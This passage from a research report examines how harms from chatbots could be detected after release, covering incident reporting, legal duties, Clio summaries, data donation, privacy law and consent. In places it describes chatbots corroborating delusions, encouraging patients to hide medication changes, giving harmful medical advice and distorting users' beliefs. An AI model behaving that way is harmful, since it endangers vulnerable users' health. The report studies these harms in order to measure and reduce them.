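OpenAI also reported that an update to GPT-5 had reduced undesirable responses by 65–80% in recent traffic, compared with the version of 15 August. In a test on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, the new version followed OpenAI's rules 92% of the time and the previous one 27%. These results concern ChatGPT's answers and don't show how many users recovered, sought help or came to harm. Clinicians who graded such answers agreed only 71–77% of the time. But the tests can be repeated on each new version before release. OpenAI said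 it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests.

### Complaints and incident databases

People can complain about a chatbot to a consumer-protection agency such as the US Federal Trade Commission. These agencies mainly deal with fraud and unfair business practices, so their forms are poorly suited to recording a medical history or model version. A complaint also requires the user to recognise the harm and blame the chatbot for it, which someone who is still deluded won't do.

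Incident databases collect published accounts of harm from AI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs one, and its entry *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026) shows why counting incidents can mislead. The entry treats the Danish study as one incident, so 38 patients became one entry. A single widely covered lawsuit could also get one. According to the entry's AI-generated summary, the study found that chatbots can worsen symptoms, although the researchers stressed that they had no evidence of cause and effect. Such databases can help people find examples of a kind of harm, but they can't show whether it became more common after an update.

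### Legal duties to report in December 2026

Drug companies must pass on reports of serious side effects. Chatbot developers have narrower duties, several of which do not yet require any reports.

| Rule | Who must report | What they must report | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable general-purpose models | Developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ training operations | Serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to health | In force since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
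| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | Providers of AI for listed uses, such as some medical and hiring tools | Serious incidents | Little practical effect until the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027 |
| California's frontier-AI law (SB 53) | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | "Critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control that causes injury | In force since January 2026 |
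| California's companion-chatbot law (SB 243) | Operators of chatbots that can meet a user's social needs | Yearly number of referrals to crisis services, and safety procedures | In force since January 2026, but annual reports begin in July 2027 |
| US medical-device rules | Manufacturers of medical devices | Deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions | In force |

The first of these is the most relevant when a user dies or becomes psychotic after talking to a general chatbot, because the Act covers incidents to which an AI system contributes indirectly. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, developers have up to 10 days to first report a death and 15 days to first report serious harm to health, and the report should name the model. But a developer must first learn of the harm and accept that its model was involved. OpenAI has denied responsibility for Adam Raine's death, and a company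 that takes that view may also decide it has nothing to report.

SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report most incidents, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law mainly concerns catastrophes, defined by thresholds such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident. An update that harmed 60 people in 60 separate conversations would probably not qualify as a catastrophe.

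The first reports under SB 243 will cover referrals made in 2026. They will be hard to interpret because the number of referrals rises if more users are suicidal or if the chatbot gets better at recognising them, so a safer update could make the figures look worse.

US medical device manufacturers generally have 30 days to report a death or serious injury that their product may have caused. The FDA's new database did not change what they must submit, according to Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026). The reporting rules cover software intended for diagnosis or treatment, but usually not general chatbots, even if many people ask them about their symptoms. OpenAI states in its terms that its services are not meant for diagnosis or treatment.

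### How a chatbot differs from a drug

A prescription states how much of a drug the patient should take, so Moslemzadeh and colleagues could check whether the risk from Vioxx rose with daily dose or length of use. A higher daily dose was not clearly more dangerous, but the risk rose after three months of use. A developer can count a user's messages or hours, but an hour of correcting spreadsheets is a very different exposure from an hour of discussing a conspiracy. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that risk usually builds up over days or weeks of conversation and rarely arises at a single moment. The number of times the chatbot agreed with a false belief might be a useful measure of dose.

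Chatbots also change too quickly for reports to accumulate. Vioxx was the same drug in 2004 as in 1999, whereas OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt late one Sunday night. If a chatbot receives 1,200 adverse-event reports a year and a faulty version is live for four days, the developer would expect about 13 reports on that version. Even if 15% of them concerned delusions, there would be only two such reports, below the usual minimum of three.

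Filing reports under the wrong version weakens a signal further. In the earlier example, suppose the developer files 100 of version A's 200 reports under other versions, and 100 of the other versions' reports under A. If each misfiled batch has the same share of delusion reports as the group it came from, A would have 20 reports of delusions out of 200, and the other versions would have 70 out of 1,200. The PRR would fall from 3 to 1.7, too low to count as a signal.

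Sentinel depends on insurance records that contain both a patient's prescriptions and later diagnoses. For chatbots, the developer knows which version someone used and the hospital knows the diagnosis, but normally neither has both. Hospitals could still adopt part of the method by running the Danish search on their own notes every month and sending only the number of cases to a central office. Vanderbilt recorded about 0.7 cases a month, far too few to show the effect of an update. Fifty similar hospitals would record about 35 a month, enough to make a doubling clear. The central office would not know whether the cause was an update, a new rival chatbot or a news story that led doctors to ask more questions.

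In one way, chatbots are easier to monitor than drugs. A developer may have a full record of what its chatbot told the user, while a drug regulator can't observe what a tablet did inside a patient.

### What a usable report would contain

Clinicians could start by routinely asking patients about chatbot use in psychiatric appointments, as Bergson and colleagues recommend. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a case report, suggests asking which models patients use, how often, for what purpose, and how this affects their work and relationships. A dedicated reporting system would need this information and several other details.

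| Information | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|
| Dates of first use, first symptoms and the harm itself | To see which came first and which versions were live |
| Product, model and, if the person agrees, account or conversation details | To let the developer look up the exact version and system prompt |
| How long, how often and for what the person used it | To estimate exposure |
| What the chatbot wrote, in its own words where possible | To check memory against the record and search for similar answers |
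| Diagnosis, who made it, earlier illness, drugs and recent life events | To consider other causes |
| What happened after the person stopped using it | To see whether the problem eased, bearing in mind any treatment |
| Who is reporting, and whether news coverage or a lawyer prompted them | To allow for publicity |

Few patients could fill in all of this, and requiring it would discourage reports. The dates matter most, because a developer that keeps good records can work out the version from the dates and the account.

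Even with such a system, most harm would go unreported, and a count of complaints could lead to alarming headlines about whichever chatbot has the most users. If developers ran the system, they would be collecting evidence for lawsuits against them and might be tempted not to look closely. An independent body would be more trustworthy, but it would need the developers' help to identify versions. It could make misleading headlines less likely by publishing each version's user count alongside the reports and stating how many reports arrived after major news coverage.

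A few detailed reports could still be very useful. Suppose three doctors report that the same chatbot encouraged patients to hide a change in medication from their doctors. The developer could look for that advice in random samples of conversations with the current and previous versions. If it appeared in 40 of every million conversations with the current version and 10 of every million with the previous one, the developer would have evidence of a regression that the three reports alone could not provide. The developer would still need to rule out differences in what users asked, for example by giving both versions the same requests.

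## Privacy and consent when users are followed over time

A developer can search old conversations for a piece of dangerous advice only if it still has them and is allowed to read them. Privacy rules often require the developer to delete conversations or forbid it from reading them. These rules protect people who have told a chatbot things they would tell nobody else, but they also limit which harms the developer can find.

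### Reading one conversation at a time

Ideally, *Who's in Charge?* would have measured every form of disempowerment, but privacy restrictions limited it to single transcripts. It therefore defined disempowerment within a particular situation. It also used warning signs such as attachment and vulnerability, partly because a model could recognise them in one conversation.

Suppose a man asks Claude in March whether to quit his job, and Claude encourages him to. In May he opens a new chat and asks how to negotiate with his landlord over unpaid rent. Neither conversation looks harmful by itself. *Who's in Charge?* acknowledges that researchers often need several conversations to learn whether someone acted on advice, and recommends interviews and multi-session studies.

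In a hypothetical group of 1,000 users who regret following a chatbot's advice, 100 say so in the same chat, 200 mention it in a new one and 700 never tell the chatbot. A model that reads each chat separately could match the regret to the advice in only 100 cases, while one that links each user's chats could do so in 300. Finding the other 700 would require asking them.

Deletion limits research too. Anthropic deletes ordinary Claude chats sooner than rated ones, so the team could study the trend since 2024 only in rated chats, where problems may be more common. Short retention also makes slow harms harder to investigate. The man who replaced table salt with bromide did so for three months before he reached hospital, and a developer that deleted chats after 30 days would have lost his by then.

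### How Clio summarises conversations

The team used Clio, a tool that lets Anthropic's staff study conversations without reading them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, introduced it, and Anthropic now calls it Anthropic Insights. It works roughly as follows:

1. A language model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user is trying to do. It leaves out names and other identifying details.
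2. The software counts the answers to multiple-choice questions and groups similar answers to open-ended ones.
3. A model writes a short description of each group, and the software discards groups with too few conversations or accounts.
4. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any group that would reveal private information.

Clio's minimum group size can hide rare harms. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from Clio's summaries, gives 50 chats as an example minimum. If a harm occurs in one of every 50,000 conversations, a sample of 250,000 would contain about five cases, so Clio would discard them or merge them into a broader group. The developer would need a sample of 2.5 million conversations to expect 50 cases.

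Small counts also make it harder to compare two versions of a chatbot. If 30 accounts on the old version and 90 on the new one show a harm, Clio reports the 90 and withholds the 30. A researcher can infer only that the old count was below 50, and therefore that the number rose by at least about 80%, when it actually tripled.

Clio's descriptions also need to be read with care. Anthropic warns outside researchers that Clio tends to exaggerate problems, for example by labelling ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice". Two runs on the same data produce different groups, so a change in a group's size between model versions may not reflect a real difference. In the original tests, about 3% of conversations did not clearly fit their group's description. Those tests covered only what people talked about, and nobody has established how well Clio describes a user's emotional state or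 the model's behaviour. Anthropic recommends multiple-choice questions for estimating how common something is.

Clio's privacy protection is also hard to prove. Tamkin and colleagues say its written descriptions make it difficult to apply formal guarantees such as *differential privacy*, which sets a mathematical limit on how much a result can reveal about any one person. They tested the protections instead. In 2026 Anthropic gave a group at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify users from published results. The group identified nobody, though it linked one description to a popular open-source software project.

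Anthropic responded by planning to substantially increase the minimum number of users per group. This should improve privacy, but it will also hide more of the rare harms.

### Three bugs and the chats engineers could not open

In early August 2025 users began complaining that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the problem to three faults in the systems that run the models. The earliest, which began on 5 August, sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers with the wrong configuration. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The last sometimes made the software skip the most likely next word.

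The complaints at first looked like normal variation, and Anthropic did not start investigating until late August. Its privacy controls then made the work harder, because they restrict engineers' access to conversations, especially those users have not submitted as feedback. Engineers could not examine many of the bad answers they needed in order to find or reproduce the faults.

Privacy was only one cause of the delay, and Anthropic does not estimate how much time it added. The company's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The faults also overlapped and affected different platforms in different ways. On 29 August, a routine change in how staff distributed requests among servers greatly worsened the server fault. Complaints jumped that day, but staff did not immediately connect them with the change. At its peak two days later, the fault affected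 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, up from 0.8% at the start.

Engineers might have found the server fault sooner by comparing user ratings across servers, without reading any chats. Suppose users complained three times as often about answers from the wrong servers. With 0.8% of requests affected, total complaints would rise by only 1.6%, too little to notice. But if the engineers matched each rating to the server that handled the request, they would see that one group of servers drew complaints at three times the rate of the rest.

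The other two faults were probably harder to find this way, because someone had to see what was wrong with the answers. Anthropic has promised tools for investigating user reports without sacrificing privacy, and asks users to keep sending feedback, which lets engineers read the conversation with the user's knowledge. Feedback can reveal a Thai greeting in the middle of an English sentence, but not errors that users don't notice.

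### Who shares their chats

Researchers can also ask users to donate their conversations. For *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford-led team surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. The team paid $4 for the ten-minute survey and another $20 to anyone who shared their chats. Only 237 people (21%) did, providing 464,687 messages.

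Donors installed a browser extension that exported their chats to their own computers. Before uploading the file, they could remove sensitive passages and choose which conversations to share. This gave them control, but the researchers could not know what donors had left out. The procedure probably also discouraged people who were less comfortable with computers.

Donors differed from other survey participants. Single people had about 1.5 times the odds of donating, after adjusting for other characteristics. People with lower well-being and people who confided more in chatbots were also more likely to donate. It is unclear whether donors used Character.AI more or less heavily than others, because the paper's text and table conflict.

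The donated chats may therefore over-represent unhappy users, while a follow-up survey may lose them. Zhang and colleagues used a statistical correction that estimates each person's chance of donating from their age, gender, relationship status and time on the platform. The correction can't recover conversations that donors withheld.

The donated chats still revealed things that a short survey would miss. Only 11.8% of survey participants named companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but emotional or social support came up in 80.3% of donated sessions. Some of this was role-play, so the figure doesn't mean most users were seeking help for themselves. Suicidal thoughts appeared in 18% of the conversations in which users disclosed the most about themselves, which helps explain why many people would rather not share their chats.

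Even if the donors are typical users, a sample of 237 people may contain no example of a rare harm. The chance of finding at least one person who has experienced the harm is about 95% if it affects one user in 80, but about 21% if it affects one in 1,000. The researchers also had no access to Character.AI's records of changes to its models or moderation, so they could not have linked a harm to an update.

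### Health data and deletion under European law

Following users for months raises legal questions that collecting thumbs-up ratings mostly does not. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company that collects data for one purpose may not reuse it for an incompatible one. Scientific research counts as compatible if the researchers take suitable precautions. Privately funded research can qualify, but a developer that secretly compares two versions of a chatbot to decide which to sell would probably have a weaker claim to this exception.

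The rules are stricter for health data, which a company may process only under specific exceptions, such as the person's explicit consent or certain kinds of research. These rules can matter even when a user never names a diagnosis. In 2022 the EU's highest court ruled that information from which others can infer someone's sexual orientation is sensitive data. By the same reasoning, a developer that labels someone as possibly suicidal is probably creating health data.

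Users can withdraw their consent at any time and ask a company to delete their data. The GDPR lets researchers refuse deletion if it would make the study impossible or seriously damage it, but using this exception against someone who regrets confiding in a chatbot would be hard to defend ethically. If researchers honour every request, they may lose data from the people whose chats went worst. A developer could ask departing participants whether it may keep a brief anonymous record, such as which version they used and whether they felt worse, and delete the rest.

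The GDPR does not cover anonymous data, but a study that follows people can't be fully anonymous while it is running. Anthropic judges its published data against three criteria in draft European guidelines: nobody should be able to single out a person's record, match it to other information about them or infer something specific about them. But a follow-up study has to match each person's later answers to their earlier ones. Replacing names with codes reduces the risk, but the data still count as personal as long as someone can connect the codes to people. Researchers can publish anonymous totals once the study is finished.

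### The order that stopped OpenAI from deleting chats

A company can't always keep its promise to delete data. In May 2025 a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have erased, as possible evidence in a copyright case involving the New York Times and other publishers. OpenAI normally removed chats within 30 days of a user deleting them. The order applied to consumer accounts, whose owners had no part in the dispute. OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended that September, but in November the judge told the company to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

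If a developer tracked each user's distress over several months, the record would reveal far more than a single chat, and lawyers could demand it too. American health researchers can obtain a National Institutes of Health certificate of confidentiality, which protects participants' identifiable data from most legal demands. Such records may therefore be safer with an outside research team than with the developer.

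Data can also leak by accident. In July 2026, Cox alleged in *Anthropic criticized for privacy-by-design failures due to alleged exposure of user data* that many users' Claude chats and creations were appearing in Google search results.

Deleting everything quickly also has a downside for users. Saved chats helped reporters and Bowen Wan's parents see what GPT-4o had told her about her epilepsy medication. Nobody could have checked this if both she and the company had deleted the chats.

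### Facebook's emotion experiment

In June 2014 Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users. For a week in January 2012, Facebook had hidden some emotionally positive posts from one group's news feeds and some negative ones from another's. People who saw fewer positive posts wrote slightly fewer positive words, and the same held for negative posts and words. The effects were tiny, around one word in a thousand.

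Facebook had not asked these people to take part or told them about the experiment. The researchers argued that users had consented by accepting the company's data policy when they joined. After a public outcry, the journal published a statement of concern that the study might not have fully respected informed consent or given people a chance to opt out. As a private company, Facebook did not have to follow US rules for federally funded research on people.

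A chatbot developer that tests a warmer version on some of its users is doing something similar, even if it measures only how often they return. Measuring their loneliness as well would make the test more useful, but also more intrusive if done secretly. Accepting the terms of service is poor evidence that someone agreed to either kind of test. A developer should ask separately for permission to assign people a version at random, link their chats and contact them later, because someone may accept one and refuse another. It should also let people refuse without losing access to the chatbot.

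Jeffrey Hancock, one of the Facebook researchers, later worked on the Character.AI study, whose participants gave informed consent and were paid. Asking for consent made the sample much smaller and less typical.

### People who appear in other people's chats

Users can't consent on behalf of the people they write about, and chats about personal problems often mention other people. In *Who's in Charge?*, the beliefs Claude was most likely to distort were about what someone else was thinking or feeling. If a user writes that her sister is depressed and drinking again, the developer has health information about a woman who may never have used the product. Under the GDPR, the sister could ask the developer to delete it, but she would first have to know it existed.

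Linking a user's chats makes the people they mention easier to identify. Suppose one conversation mentions that the user's sister lives in a town of 20,000 people, another that she is a teacher and a third that she had twins last year. If one resident in 100 is a teacher, the first two facts leave 200 candidates. If one teacher in 200 had twins, the third fact leaves only one, even if her name has been removed from every chat.

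Protecting the privacy of people whom users mention in chats can conflict with preventing harm to them. To notice a danger like the one Suzanne Adams faced from her son, OpenAI would have to search a user's chats for what he writes about his mother. A reasonable compromise is to let software look for threats to other people, but to remove details about those people from any data that researchers keep.

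### Four ways to follow users

No method reaches everyone or avoids every privacy risk.

| Method | What it can detect | Whom or what it misses | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in panel | Changes in mood, health and relationships, even after someone leaves the product | People who never join or who drop out | Survey answers, and chat records if participants agree |
| Donated chats | What the user and the chatbot wrote over months | People who won't share, and chats that donors leave out | Full text, including details about other people |
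| Linking on the user's device | Repeated problems or growing distress, compared by version | People who change devices or delete the app | A few coded answers, plus a history that anyone with access to the device might read |
| Aggregate queries through a tool such as Clio | Common patterns across many conversations | Rare harms and changes in the same person | Group counts and descriptions, while the developer still holds the text |

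An opt-in panel can include people who no longer appear in the developer's own records. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them (37%) again about a year later, including 108 who had stopped using it. People who used chatbots more intensively at the follow-up tended to spend less time with others in person and to have lower well-being. The researchers measured all three in the same survey, so it is unclear which came first. The 743 people who did not answer the follow-up may have fared differently.

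Even the follow-up message can reveal private information. A notification asking whether someone has left their partner could put them in danger if the partner sees it. A neutral message asking the person to sign in would be safer.

Aggregate queries avoid contacting anyone, but outside researchers have to rely on the developer. In the 2026 pilot with Stanford, Oxford and METR, Anthropic chose the partners, paid for the analysis and reviewed the results before sharing them. It removed or edited groups covering 3–4% of the conversations in each study, partly to avoid publicising ways around Claude's safeguards. The partners were free to publish unfavourable findings. Anthropic says it would have to reconsider the privacy risks before letting researchers follow individuals.

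Linking on the device could fill part of this gap. The user's phone would keep the chat history, and a small model on it would check whether the user had returned with the same unsolved problem. The phone would then send the developer only yes or no and the version number. To protect users further, it could send the true answer 75% of the time and the opposite answer 25% of the time. If p is the true share of users who return, the share of phones that send yes is

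0.75p + 0.25(1 − p) = 0.25 + 0.5p

A true rate of 5% produces 27.5% yes answers, and a rate of 6% produces 28%. The developer can calculate the true rate from the share of yes answers, but it learns little about any one person. If the true rate is 5% and a phone sends yes, there is only about a 14% chance that its owner actually returned.

This is a simple form of differential privacy, and it requires many more users. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 6%, the developer would need about 126,000 users per version, compared with about 8,200 if every phone sent the true answer. A large company could reach that many people, but a university could not. Each phone should also send its answer only once, because a developer that received a new random answer every day could average them and work out the true one. The developer would also need volunteers willing to share their chats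 to check that the model on the phone works, since it never sees the chats otherwise.

### Whether follow-up amounts to surveillance

The case for following users is that chatbot companies already do it for commercial reasons. OpenAI and Meta, for example, have both checked whether users come back. If such companies refuse to look for harm on privacy grounds, their users are still tracked but lose the benefit of anyone noticing that a new version is making them ill. Outsiders also have an interest, and Anthropic argues that sharing no data would leave the world "navigating this technological change blind".

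A company can measure retention with little more than dates and account numbers, but to find out whether someone is becoming suicidal or losing touch with their family, it needs to know what they write or ask them directly. Once the company has a system for recording this information, it may be tempted to use the information for advertising, or the police may ask for access. Users have little power to check what the company does with it.

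Monitoring can itself cause harm. Some people confide in a chatbot because they believe nobody is watching. If they learn that software is tracking signs of suicidal thoughts, they may stop mentioning such thoughts, and their measured rate will fall even as these people get less help. Someone who already believes that the police are spying on them may take a follow-up message as proof.

These objections are strongest against a permanent, linked file on every user, which most studies don't need. A few thousand volunteers are enough to detect a small average change in well-being, and the researchers could delete the links between each person's answers after the final survey. Studying very rare harms requires hundreds of thousands of people, more than would volunteer. For those studies, the developer could use coded answers from devices or aggregate counts, as long as an outside body checks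 what data the developer collects and when it deletes them.

The most private methods, such as having a phone send only a coded answer, let the developer count people who may be suicidal but not contact them. A system that can alert someone has to identify the user, and it will sometimes identify people who aren't at risk. Participants should know before they join whether anyone will respond to what they write, because a person in crisis may otherwise assume that help is coming.
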